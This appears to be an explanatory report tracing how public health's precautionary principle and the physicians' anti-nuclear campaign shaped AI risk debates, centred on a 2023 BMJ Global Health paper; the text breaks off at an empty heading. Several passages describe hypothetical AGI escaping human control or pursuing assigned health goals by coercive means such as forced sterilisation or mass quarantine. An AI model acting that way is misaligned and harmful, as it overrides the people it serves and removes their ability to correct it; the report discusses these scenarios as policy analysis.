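# How public health's precautionary framing entered AI risk debates, and what it changed

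## Precaution in public health and the AI risk debate of 2023

During 2023 a number of doctors, medical journals and health bodies described artificial intelligence as a danger to human health, and some of them asked governments to act before there was proof of harm. Until then, computer scientists and philosophers had led the debate over AI risk, and the main worry was that very capable AI might one day cause human extinction. What this report calls the health framing presents AI risk as a threat to human health that health professionals have a duty to prevent. Those who use it mainly call for precaution, an idea from public health and environmental law. People in those fields have argued for decades over exactly what precaution requires.

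### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious or irreversible harm. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, and the World Charter for Nature first recognized it internationally in 1982. Lawyers usually cite the wording in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

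That sentence removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not oblige a government to take any particular measure, and any measure still has to be worth its cost. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, classes it as a weak version of the principle, one that lets regulators act before they fully understand a risk but leaves the decision to them.

European beef policy in the 1990s followed the weak version of the precautionary principle. In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a new and fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Nobody could yet say how many would fall ill. The European Commission banned exports of British beef within days. Opponents challenged the ban in court, and the European Court of Justice upheld it in May 1998. The judges held that when a risk to health is uncertain,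 the European institutions may protect people "without having to wait until the reality and seriousness of those risks" are plain. The ruling allowed the authorities to act on incomplete evidence, but it did not require beef farmers to prove anything. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) cites the ruling among its legal foundations.

The strong version of the precautionary principle does require proof. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) brought 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists to Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, including Ted Schettler of Physicians for Social Responsibility, which had made its name campaigning against nuclear weapons. Their statement, reproduced in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), goes well beyond the Rio Declaration.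 Under it, precautionary measures "should be taken" when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and whoever wants to go ahead with the activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof.

Sachs, who defends the strong version, narrows the Wingspread wording. He would apply it only to serious threats, a threshold the Wingspread text lacks. He would also require a maker to show only that a product is safe enough by the legislature's standard, not that it carries zero risk. Sunstein (2003), the leading American critic of the idea, objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that it forbids every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk.

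Medicines are the standard public health case of precaution. In the 1930s an untested American drug, Elixir Sulfanilamide, poisoned more than a hundred people. According to the FDA (the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator), a 1938 law then required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they could sell it. But if the agency failed to act on an application in time, the drug was approved automatically. Congress reversed that default in 1962, after the scandal over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries and that an FDA officer had kept off the American market. Since then new drugs have needed premarket approval, which means that a company may sell a product only after a regulator has accepted evidence of its safety.

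The American Toxic Substances Control Act, as it stood when Sachs wrote, instead required the government to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict an industrial chemical. The same ambiguous evidence would therefore keep a chemical on sale but not a drug. Most disputes about precaution are over what should happen by default when the evidence is ambiguous.

The European Commission's guidelines fall between the Rio and Wingspread statements. Scientists first have to identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate it as fully as the data allow. Political authorities then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They can respond with a ban, a research project or a recommendation, but the response should be proportionate, consistent with what they do in similar cases, and open to revision as evidence comes in. They should weigh costs against benefits and put health ahead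 of economic considerations. The Commission puts the burden of proof on producers for drugs, pesticides, food additives and similar products. It allows this case by case elsewhere but refuses to make it a general rule. Requiring AI companies to prove their systems safe before release would, in effect, extend the rule for drugs and pesticides to AI.

### Prevention and the determinants of health

Public health tries to prevent disease in whole populations rather than treat individual patients, and it has long acted on incomplete evidence. *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee et al., 2001), a study for the European Environment Agency, describes an early use of precaution in London in 1854, when the physician John Snow persuaded parish officials to remove the handle from a water pump during a cholera outbreak. Robert Koch identified the bacterium responsible some thirty years later.

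Most of the study's other cases show the harm of delay instead. The first clear and credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. A century later, the study still projected that many thousands of Europeans would die over the following fifty years of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos dust. Waiting is so harmful because the illness appears long after exposure. By the time enough people have died to prove the danger, the exposures that will cause the next few decades of deaths have already happened. Martuzzi and Tickner (2004), in *The precautionary principle*, a book they edited for the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO), add tobacco and lead to the list.

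These histories give the health argument for precaution most of its emotional force. The hazards in them are well known because the warnings proved right, so the histories cannot show how often early warnings prove wrong, or what society would have given up by acting on all of them.

Public health also looks for causes outside medicine. The determinants of health are the social, economic, political and environmental conditions that shape how healthy a population is, such as income, housing and air quality. According to the foreword to Martuzzi and Tickner's book, decisions in fields that seem distant from health can still help or harm it, because modern societies are so interconnected. AI can affect people's health in this way without being used in a hospital. If software takes over most of the clerical work in a town, the people who lose their jobs may become ill more often, and medical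 device regulators would have had no reason to examine the software.

Health professionals sort prevention into three levels by timing. Primary prevention stops harm before it starts, as a vaccine does. For AI, that could mean testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and withholding it if it has them.

Secondary prevention catches problems at their early signs, as cancer screening does. A 2023 commentary from the O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University, cites a study of a health care algorithm under which Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to be referred for extra care. This happened because Black patients had historically spent less on care, which they had less access to. A hospital that audits such a tool early can correct it before the referral gap lowers Black patients' survival rates.

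Tertiary prevention limits the damage once harm has occurred. The same commentary mentions a chatbot that gave dieting advice on a helpline for people with eating disorders. The remaining steps at that stage are to withdraw the chatbot and look after the callers it hurt.

### Existential risk and AGI

Human extinction would leave no one to treat, and its early signs might come too late to act on, so arguments about extinction are almost entirely arguments for primary prevention.

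The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2013, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) adopts it. The definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A worldwide dictatorship that could never fall would therefore qualify, even with billions of people alive under it. A pandemic that killed fifty million people and then passed would be among the worst events on record for public health, but it would not meet this definition.

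Most scenarios in which AI is an existential risk involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The fear is that people could lose control of such a system, or build it with goals that turn out to conflict with human survival. There is no agreed test for AGI, so any law that used the term would need to define it more exactly before a regulator could apply it.

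The evidence on existential risk from AI differs from the evidence on asbestos because there are no cases to count. Druzin and colleagues argue that, under the precautionary principle, international law already obliges states to regulate against extinction by AI. Yet they concede that scientists have reached no consensus on whether AI poses an existential threat. They can point instead to expert opinion, such as a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which more than a third thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

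People argue for action under this kind of uncertainty in two ways. Bostrom weighs the size of the loss by its probability. On that reasoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million, so even a small probability justifies a great deal of effort. Precaution, the second approach, is meant for situations in which nobody can supply a credible probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a decision rule for such situations called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

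Maximin is far too cautious to apply to every decision. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible 15 to avoid a 5. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases where probabilities are unavailable or very unreliable, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, the people deciding care relatively little about the gains they forgo, and the threat is realistic. Nobody disputes that extinction from AI would be unacceptable. People disagree about the forgone gains, which matter a great deal to anyone who expects AI to cure diseases, and about whether the extinction scenarios are realistic enough to count. The Commission's guidelines raise a similar difficulty, since they require "reasonable grounds for concern" from a preliminary scientific evaluation. A biased referral algorithm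 easily meets that requirement, but experts disagree about whether the risk of extinction does.

### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

Calls for precaution in AI predate 2023. About five years earlier, the policy researcher Maciej Kuziemski urged governments to apply the precautionary principle to AI in an article carried by Gulf Times, and cited public health as a field that already used it. He saw scholars split between those who debated extinction and those who studied fairness and jobs, with neither side able to back its forecasts. Estimates of the jobs that automation would destroy ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. He thought policy could not wait for the science to settle, and he wanted to shift the burden of responsibility onto the creators of algorithms, for instance by requiring them to make automated decisions explainable. In 2021, the International Committee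 of the Red Cross warned that AI in weapons might make catastrophic mistakes faster than people could step in. That April, the European Commission proposed its AI Act, which would place stricter obligations on riskier systems.

The AI risk debate gained a larger audience in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the O'Neill Institute reported that an estimated 100 million people used it and similar services in January. Four documents followed in the spring.

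On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The letter warned of propaganda, of machines that might replace people, and of losing "control of our civilization". It asked laboratories to use the pause to agree on protocols that would make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This put the burden of proof on developers and held them to the standard of a criminal court, which amounts to the strong precautionary principle, although the letter did not name it. The letter also cited biomedical technologies that society had already halted, including human cloning and changes to the human germline. More than 33,000 people had signed by the middle of the year, but no pause followed.

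On 9 May, *BMJ Global Health* published a paper in which doctors and public health specialists called AI a threat to human health and existence. On 16 May, WHO called for caution in using large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, in health care.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published its statement on 30 May. In one sentence, it called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 600 people had signed by the time of the O'Neill Institute's commentary, including the chief executives of several AI companies. Unlike the pause letter, which had called on particular companies to stop a particular activity, the May statement proposed no measures, so a chief executive could sign it without changing what their company did.

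### Telling influence from coincidence

Doctors warned about AI early in May 2023, and the heads of AI companies compared it to a pandemic before the month ended, but the first probably did not lead to the second. Writers on existential risk had set AI beside pandemics and nuclear war for years, and *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that Bostrom co-edited, has chapters on all three. WHO's call for caution probably did not prompt the G7 leaders' commitment to discussions on AI governance four days later, on 20 May, because governments normally negotiate such texts for weeks beforehand. ChatGPT had provoked so many people and institutions at once that almost any two reactions to it fell close together, so their order is very weak evidence that one led to the other.

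Three better tests are policy uptake, alliances and changes in the content of proposals. Policy uptake means that the health argument, or proposals that health groups made, appeared in laws, official guidance or regulators' decisions. Alliances are working relations between health organisations and AI safety groups, such as a joint campaign or shared money, and do not include individuals merely signing the same open letter. The content of proposals changed if plans for governing AI came to include something they had lacked before health professionals joined the debate. Evidence on each test can be strong, middling or weak.

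| Test | Direct citation (strong) | Shared wording or instrument (middling) | Coincidence in time (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy uptake | An official report cites a health body on the dangers of AI | A law makes AI companies report harms after release, as drug makers must | A government acts on AI a few weeks after a medical journal's warning |
| Alliances | Both organisations sign a joint statement, or one funds the other | Two groups campaign for the same draft bill | Both groups speak out in the same month |
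| Content of proposals | An AI safety group credits drug regulation for its plan | A plan contains staged trials like those for a new drug, without credit | Proposals become stricter after doctors enter the debate |

The middle column takes the most judgement, because a resemblance is stronger evidence of influence the rarer it is. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, used the Center for AI Safety's sentence in an address to the United Nations General Assembly, as Druzin and colleagues record. The same 22 words in the same order leave no real doubt that the source was the Center, an AI safety group. A licensing scheme for AI is much harder to trace. Drugs need approval before sale, but so do pesticides and airliners, and nuclear power stations need a licence before they can run. Unless the drafters said which of these they had in mind, the scheme is at best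 moderate evidence that medicine influenced them.

Citations can also mislead. An official may cite a medical paper after settling the policy on other grounds, and a legislator may take an idea from a doctor's testimony without crediting it. Earlier drafts, where they survive, are often better evidence of influence. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than a year after the *BMJ Global Health* paper, but the paper cannot have influenced any provision that was already in the April 2021 proposal.

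## How physicians who campaigned against nuclear weapons took up AI

At least two of the five people who wrote the May 2023 *BMJ Global Health* paper held senior posts in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors' groups that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Since the early 1960s, doctors in the movement that produced IPPNW had argued that nuclear war was a medical problem and that only prevention could deal with it. The paper applies much of the same argument to AI.

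### The medical case against nuclear war

In the early 1960s, many Americans thought a nuclear war with the Soviet Union was likely, but few knew what one would do to a city. A group of Boston doctors set out to estimate the effects, as Miller (2018) recounts in *Chain Reactions*, a history in Harvard Medical School's magazine. They met at the home of the cardiologist Bernard Lown, called themselves Physicians for Social Responsibility, and published their results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 31 May 1962.

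The doctors assumed a simplified version of an attack that a congressional subcommittee considered likely, with a 20-megaton bomb on Boston and an 8-megaton bomb on an air base about 20 miles away. Using data from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the wartime firestorm in Hamburg, they estimated that about two million of the area's 3.3 to 3.7 million people would die at once and another million would need medical care. Within four miles of the explosion, the blast would destroy even deep shelters and most of the region's hospitals, and kill most of its doctors.

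In one of the papers, Lown, Victor Sidel and Jack Geiger concluded that the surviving doctors could do very little for a million badly injured people. They expected patients to ask for euthanasia every day, and existing codes of medical ethics offered no easy guidance. They argued that doctors therefore had to take up "a new area of preventive medicine, the prevention of thermonuclear war".

The movement became international in December 1980, when six Soviet and American doctors met in Geneva. Lown and Yevgeny Chazov, a Soviet cardiologist he had known for years, had arranged the meeting by letter. According to the Nobel Foundation's *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1986), the six agreed on four rules for the new organisation. It would deal only with nuclear war, and its members would act out of their professional commitment to protect life. They would circulate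 the same facts in East and West, and they would take no position on the specific policies of any government. The last rule probably made IPPNW possible, since Soviet members could hardly have criticised their own government's missiles in public.

Within five years IPPNW had affiliates in 40 countries, representing more than 145,000 health professionals. In June 1982 its doctors appeared on Soviet national television to discuss the medical effects of nuclear war. Millions of Russians saw the programme, according to IPPNW's *Studies, reports, other print resources (chronological)*, but American networks refused to show it.

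WHO also took up the subject in 1981, when the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of its member states, asked for an expert committee on what the organisation could do to help prevent nuclear war. The committee reported in 1983 that no health service could cope with the wounded from even a single one-megaton bomb. The Assembly endorsed this finding and called nuclear weapons "the greatest immediate threat to the health and welfare of mankind" (Ruff 2024, *Re-engaging WHO on nuclear weapons and health*). A second WHO report, *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services* (1987), added newer research on how smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had lectured on a nuclear war in Europe at IPPNW's 1982 congress, belonged to the group that wrote the second report, so some of the movement's material probably reached WHO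 directly.

### How the argument works

The doctors' method has four steps:

1. Describe the casualties of a nuclear attack on a particular place.
2. Show that medicine could not treat them.
3. Conclude that prevention is the only remedy.
4. Use the public's trust in doctors, and doctors' ties with colleagues abroad, to press governments.

Physicians turned nuclear war from a military question into a medical one by showing that medicine could not cope with it. In an interview quoted by Drollette (2018), Helen Caldicott of Physicians for Social Responsibility recalled that journalists used to ask why doctors were discussing "a political issue". Doctors know how many burns patients a hospital can treat, even though they have no special knowledge of how many missiles a country needs.

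The organisers of IPPNW's second congress, held in Cambridge in April 1982, called this medical knowledge "the essential basis of our claim to be heard". They asked participants to keep their political opinions out of the formal sessions, but the Royal College of General Practitioners still advised its president to stay away in case the meeting became political. It sent its journal's editor to observe instead, and he described the episode in *The Second Congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Barley, 1982).

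The medical findings could embarrass a government even if no doctor commented on policy. The British Medical Association concluded in a study that Britain's health care would break down after a Soviet attack of any size unless the country kept its doctors on a permanent war footing. The Wellcome Collection, a London museum and library of medical history, reports that the study caused concern within the British government, which had been advising households on how to survive an attack.

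The conclusion that only prevention works does not settle how to prevent a war. Supporters of nuclear deterrence also wanted to prevent one, and thought keeping the weapons was the way to do it. WHO's experts said in 1987 that it was not for them to outline the political steps. Sir Douglas Black, president of the Royal College of Physicians, told the Cambridge congress that doctors had no "special mandate to dictate to politicians" on how to avoid war, although he personally favoured abolishing nuclear weapons.

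It is hard to establish how much the doctors achieved. In *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?*, Lee, Kellis and colleagues (2025) credit Physicians for Social Responsibility with a part in President Kennedy's decision to sign the 1963 treaty against above-ground nuclear tests, and IPPNW with a part in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But their source for the second claim is an article by Lown and Chazov.

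There is better evidence that the doctors influenced international institutions. In 1993, on IPPNW's initiative, the World Health Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would break international law. The Court declined to answer that question, but in 1996 it answered a broader one from the UN General Assembly, finding that using the weapons would generally be unlawful. According to Ruff, a former co-president of IPPNW, the Court relied on WHO's evidence about the effects on health. IPPNW later started the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which took an active part in negotiating a treaty to ban them. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the treaty, but no nuclear-armed state supports it. The doctors' account of the facts entered official documents, but there is much less evidence that it changed what nuclear-armed governments did.

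### The 2023 paper

IPPNW's rule of dealing only with nuclear war came under pressure when the Cold War ended. Kellis (2025), in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, mentions a 1991 proposal that the organisation take on everything that threatened "global security". AI could have fallen within even the narrow rule, because it may make an accidental nuclear war more likely. But the 2023 paper covers much that is unrelated to nuclear weapons.

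Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues wrote *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (2023) as individual experts, so the paper's demands did not commit IPPNW. Ruth Mitchell chaired IPPNW's board, and Carlos Umaña was the organization's co-president. Their co-authors were Asha Asokan, David McCoy of the United Nations University in Kuala Lumpur, and Frederik Federspiel of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine.

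The paper first notes the risks of AI within medicine, such as mistakes that injure patients, breaches of privacy and biased software. It then describes three ways that misusing narrow AI (AI built for particular tasks) could harm health through its social, political and economic determinants.

The first threats the paper describes are manipulation and surveillance. AI can quickly sort huge collections of personal data, which lets governments and companies watch people or target them with persuasive messages. The paper argues that, combined with deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio), this could cause "a general breakdown in trust" and drive social conflict, which would damage public health. For a faked video to lead to injuries, it has to deceive people, the deception has to deepen divisions, and those divisions have to turn violent. Doctors know a good deal about what violence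 does to health, but they have much less evidence on the earlier steps.

The second threat the paper describes is autonomous weapons, which can find, select and attack people without human supervision. Manufacturers could mass-produce them cheaply and mount them on small drones, and the paper warns that they could kill "at an industrial scale". This part of the paper is closest to IPPNW's earlier work. Any military surgeon would recognise the wounds, but the weapons would let a small force kill many more people.

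The third threat from narrow AI is loss of work. The paper cites estimates that AI will displace tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over a decade. It acknowledges that ending dangerous or unpleasant work would do good, but says unemployment is strongly associated with heavy drinking, drug use, depression and a higher risk of suicide, according to passages reproduced by Common Dreams, an American news site. The paper also predicts that automation will move income from workers to the owners of capital and, according to Healthcare Leader, a British trade publication, that poorer countries will suffer more. Of the three threats, this one has the best medical evidence, because researchers have studied the health of unemployed people many times. The forecast of job losses is the weak part of the argument. Illness also explains part of the association, since people who fall ill are more likely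 to lose their jobs.

The paper's last subject is self-improving AGI. The authors write that people are trying to build machines "vastly more intelligent and powerful than ourselves". They say the potential for such machines to harm or subjugate humans, deliberately or not, "is real and has to be considered". If people connected AGI to the internet, and through it to vehicles, robots and weapons, its effects could reach almost everywhere. The authors claim only that this danger is possible, and they rely on the precautionary principle to justify their demand for action.

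### What the authors asked for

Federspiel and colleagues ask governments to prohibit certain types and uses of AI and to halt development of self-improving AGI until effective regulation is in place. They want decisions free from lobbyists' influence and international agreements to avoid an AI arms race. They ask doctors and public health specialists to take up "evidence-based advocacy for safe AI, rooted in the precautionary principle".

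The moratorium would reverse the default for AGI, much as the 1962 drug law did for new medicines. Development, which in 2023 could continue unless governments acted, would stop until there was effective regulation. But companies would not have to prove that AGI was safe for the halt to end. The wording quoted in The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023) leaves open who would judge whether the regulation was effective.

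The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, made the demand sound broader than a halt to self-improving AGI, which nobody had built in 2023. The headline of its press release, *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, and the opening sentence both describe a moratorium on AI research in general, which would also have stopped work on software that reads X-rays.

The pause letter of March 2023 probably did not prompt the paper or its overall health argument. *BMJ Global Health* puts the year of submission in its manuscript numbers, and this one is 2022-010435, so the authors almost certainly submitted a first version in 2022, perhaps even before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In the published abstract, they "echo calls for a moratorium". They may have added that demand, the paper's best known, during revision after the pause letter came out, or they may have had earlier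 calls in mind.

### Disputed facts

Some of the paper's examples are weak. It cites an "AI-driven pulse oximeter" that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, which led doctors to undertreat them. Researchers had reported this fault in ordinary pulse oximeters in 2020. These devices estimate oxygen from the light that passes through a fingertip, and skin pigment can distort the reading whether or not AI is involved.

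The example of China's social credit system is more seriously disputed. BMJ Group's summary describes a system that combines facial recognition with analysis of people's financial transactions, movements, police records and relationships. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School and other scholars of Chinese law have argued for years that no such unified system exists. Most of what Chinese officials call social credit consists of regulatory records on companies and blacklists of people who have ignored court judgments, and much of it involves no AI. Chinese police do use facial recognition and large databases to watch people, notably in Xinjiang, and that surveillance would have been a better example.

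The summary also credits AI with a role in the "subversion" of elections in Kenya in 2013 and 2017, the United States in 2016 and France in 2017. Common Dreams described the passage as referring to attempts to subvert those elections, which is easier to defend. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica worked on the Kenyan and American campaigns. But Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used standard, widely available methods, and researchers have found little evidence that its targeting decided a result. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the presidential election of August 2017 because of irregularities, unrelated to AI, in how officials had transmitted the results.

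These errors do not affect the argument about AGI. They matter because IPPNW's influence had depended on opponents being unable to fault its facts.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) described the threat as "akin to nuclear weapons in the 1980s". Some of the four steps in the doctors' method apply to AI better than others.

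The casualties of an AI catastrophe are much harder to describe than those of a nuclear war. In 1962 the Boston doctors could use records of real explosions and burns. Their successors' estimates were still very uncertain. Rotblat told the Cambridge congress that the death toll in one computer model of a limited nuclear war could vary more than fiftyfold, depending on the assumptions. But nobody doubted that a nuclear bomb on a city would kill a great many people, and doctors knew how. No AI system has caused a mass-casualty event from which doctors could make similar estimates, and experts disagree about whether AGI would kill anyone. Autonomous weapons are the exception, because surgeons know what bullets and explosives do. They could describe a drone attack on a named city much as the 1962 papers described a hypothetical nuclear attack on Boston.

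The claim that medicine could not help holds for extinction, but not for most of the other harms the paper describes. A doctor can treat depression in someone who has lost a job, and a government can pay that person unemployment benefit. Federspiel and colleagues themselves want policies "to break the association between unemployment and ill health", which would limit the damage after people had lost their jobs. These are sensible public health measures, but they mean that prevention is not the only remedy for the harm.

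Prevention also means giving up more with AI than with nuclear weapons, because AI is used to treat patients, while a ban on warheads would take nothing away from hospitals. Nobody in IPPNW would have said that nuclear war might bring a net benefit, but McCoy told reporters that whether AI brought "a net benefit or a net harm" would vary between professions and places, according to the Advisory Board (2023), an American health care research firm.

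The proposed moratorium would apply to self-improving AGI and is meant to spare the narrow AI tools used in hospitals. The distinction is clear enough for a program that only reads scans, but much less clear for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which doctors also use and which companies keep making more capable. A moratorium that covered those models might deprive patients of useful treatments, which would make it hard to meet Gardiner's condition that the forgone gains matter relatively little.

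Trust in doctors carries over only in part to AI. They can speak with authority about unemployment and wounds, but they depend on computer scientists, who disagree with one another, to judge whether software could escape human control. This weakens the claim that health professionals have a duty to act. Lee and colleagues consider the objection that campaigning against nuclear weapons goes beyond what a doctor owes, and reply that the stakes may justify even shaming colleagues who play down the threat. Shaming colleagues is harsh even when the danger is well documented, and it would be harder to justify when a doctor doubts that AGI is dangerous, as many AI researchers do.

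The ties across borders were also weaker. IPPNW had a Soviet co-founder, and in 1982 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent its congress a personal message. The AI paper had authors from Britain, the United States, Australia, Costa Rica and Malaysia, but none from China, the main rival of the United States in AI. The paper also used a Chinese government programme as a leading example of oppression, which would have made it difficult for a doctor in Beijing to sign. IPPNW's founding rule against judging particular governments would have discouraged such an example.

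In one respect, AI suits the public health approach better than nuclear weapons did. The Cold War doctors asked governments to give up their own weapons. But private companies build most advanced AI, and governments are used to restraining companies, such as drug and cigarette makers, to protect health. Anti-tobacco campaigners would recognize the paper's warning about lobbying.

*Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, responds to the Center for AI Safety's statement, which placed extinction by AI alongside nuclear war. It objects that comparing AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter as a closer match, because AI is more likely to do harm through slow and uncertain disruption of the systems people depend on.

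That comparison fits the paper's sections on distrust and unemployment, and it follows a change in the physicians' own argument against nuclear weapons. The papers of 1962 were mainly about blast, fire and radiation. By 2024 Ruff was telling diplomats in Geneva that a regional nuclear war could put more than two billion people at risk of starvation, and that famine would kill 14 to 18 times as many as the explosions. Scientists can check the climate and crop models behind those estimates against measurements, but there is no comparable model of how disinformation or job losses would spread through a society. The comparison therefore clarifies the harm without making it easier to predict.

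### Reception

The paper received wide press coverage in its first two days. Axios and Becker's Hospital Review (*AI may pose 'existential threat,' physicians warn in BMJ*) put the existential threat in their headlines, although most of the harms in the paper are less extreme. The Guardian's report, which The Irish Times reprinted, also covered the biased oximeter, deepfakes and lost jobs at some length. An AFP report, which The Star ran as *Health experts 'must raise alarm on AI threats'* (2023), mentioned the paper alongside the pause letter and the resignation from Google of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who wanted to speak about its dangers. The doctors had probably begun writing before others raised the alarm, but readers could easily have thought they were joining it.

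Doctors showed more interest in nuclear weapons than in AI. *Reducing the risks of nuclear war* (Abbasi, 2023), a joint editorial, appeared in 153 medical journals in August 2023, three months after the AI paper came out in a single journal. Physicians for Social Responsibility, IPPNW's American affiliate, did carry an article in July 2024, *Three key misconceptions in the debate about AI and existential risk*, which urged people who accept that AI might be an existential threat to treat it as a priority even if another issue worries them more.

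In May 2025 Richard Armitage, a family doctor at the University of Nottingham, wrote in *Artificial general intelligence* that health professionals had given "almost no regard" to the threat from AGI. He was arguing for more attention to the subject, so he had reason to stress its neglect. Still, he could hardly have made that complaint if the 2023 paper had started a movement among doctors like the one that followed the Boston papers.

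## A spectrum of harms compared with a focus on extinction

Most health writers who discuss AI treat extinction as one harm on a spectrum that runs from an injury to one patient to the death of everyone. Existential risk researchers focus on extinction and leave most other harms to other people. The two groups often have different priorities, although someone who uses the spectrum can still decide that extinction matters most.

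### How the approaches differ

| | Harm spectrum | Focus on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death, illness and injury on any scale, and how unequally they fall | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects |
| Whose lives, and how far ahead | People alive now and their children, usually with extra concern for the worst off | Everyone alive and, for many writers, everyone who might ever live |
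| Evidence | Recorded cases, or a known route from a cause to an illness | Reasoning about future systems, and expert opinion |
| Cause | Companies, employers and governments that use AI carelessly or for their own ends | An AI system that people cannot control, or people who use one as a weapon |
| Success | Fewer deaths and smaller gaps between rich and poor | Humanity survives |

An AI-designed virus that killed 500 million people would be near the top of the harm spectrum but would probably not count as existential. Such a virus is a more realistic worry than it was in 2023. The American epidemiologist Varma (2026) reports in *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm* that advanced models can now solve graduate-level virology problems at or near expert level.

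It is much less clear whether any pathogen could kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites two researchers who considered extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance as high as one in 30 for the coming century. A health agency can support screening orders for synthetic DNA, one of the safeguards Varma describes, without settling that dispute.

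For some threats, extinction researchers have data as good as an epidemiologist's. Astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and the chance that one will hit the Earth in the next century is estimated at about one in 120,000. The evidence on AI is mostly opinion. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, between 37.8% and 51.4% thought there was at least a one-in-ten chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. The share depended on how the question was worded, which suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate. Ord's figure for AI is one in ten, but he offers his numbers only as a guide to the right order of magnitude.

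Odds like these reached a mass audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people were learning that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

The two approaches are more similar on causes than they appear. Before an AI system could escape human control, a company would have to build it and decide to run it. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) quotes Coxon's complaint that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", which a health writer would call a commercial cause.

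It is harder to tell whether a policy has prevented extinction than whether it has prevented ordinary harms. Hospital staff can check whether deaths fall after they withdraw a biased tool, but if humanity survives to 2100, nobody will know whether safety rules prevented a catastrophe or whether none was coming. Vaccination programmes have a milder version of this problem, since nobody sees the measles outbreak that a town avoided, but epidemiologists can compare that town with one that did not vaccinate.

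### Both on one scale

The 2023 *BMJ Global Health* paper covered both lost jobs and human extinction. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, set out a fuller list of what AGI might do. It starts with cyberattacks that alter patients' records and ends with extinction, whether by deliberate extermination, by starving people of resources or as a side effect. In between are cases in which an AGI pursues a worthwhile goal by means that a health official could recognise as terrible without any training in computer science. An AGI instructed to improve maternal health might forcibly sterilise women, and one instructed to control infectious disease might quarantine everybody.

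Armitage still classed the AI systems of 2025 as narrow and treated AGI as hypothetical. That division no longer fits well, because a general-purpose model that can answer expert questions about viruses can also draft a discharge letter or talk to a suicidal teenager. The same product can cause harm at the bottom of the spectrum and near the top.

This overlap is one reason to expect work on one kind of harm to help with the other. In the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats.

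Placing harms on a shared scale does not settle how much attention each should get. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) moves within a few sentences from the worry that students will let ChatGPT answer their essay questions to the worry that a rogue actor will use AI to make a super-lethal biological weapon. A health ministry with a fixed budget would need a way to rank the two.

### A worked example

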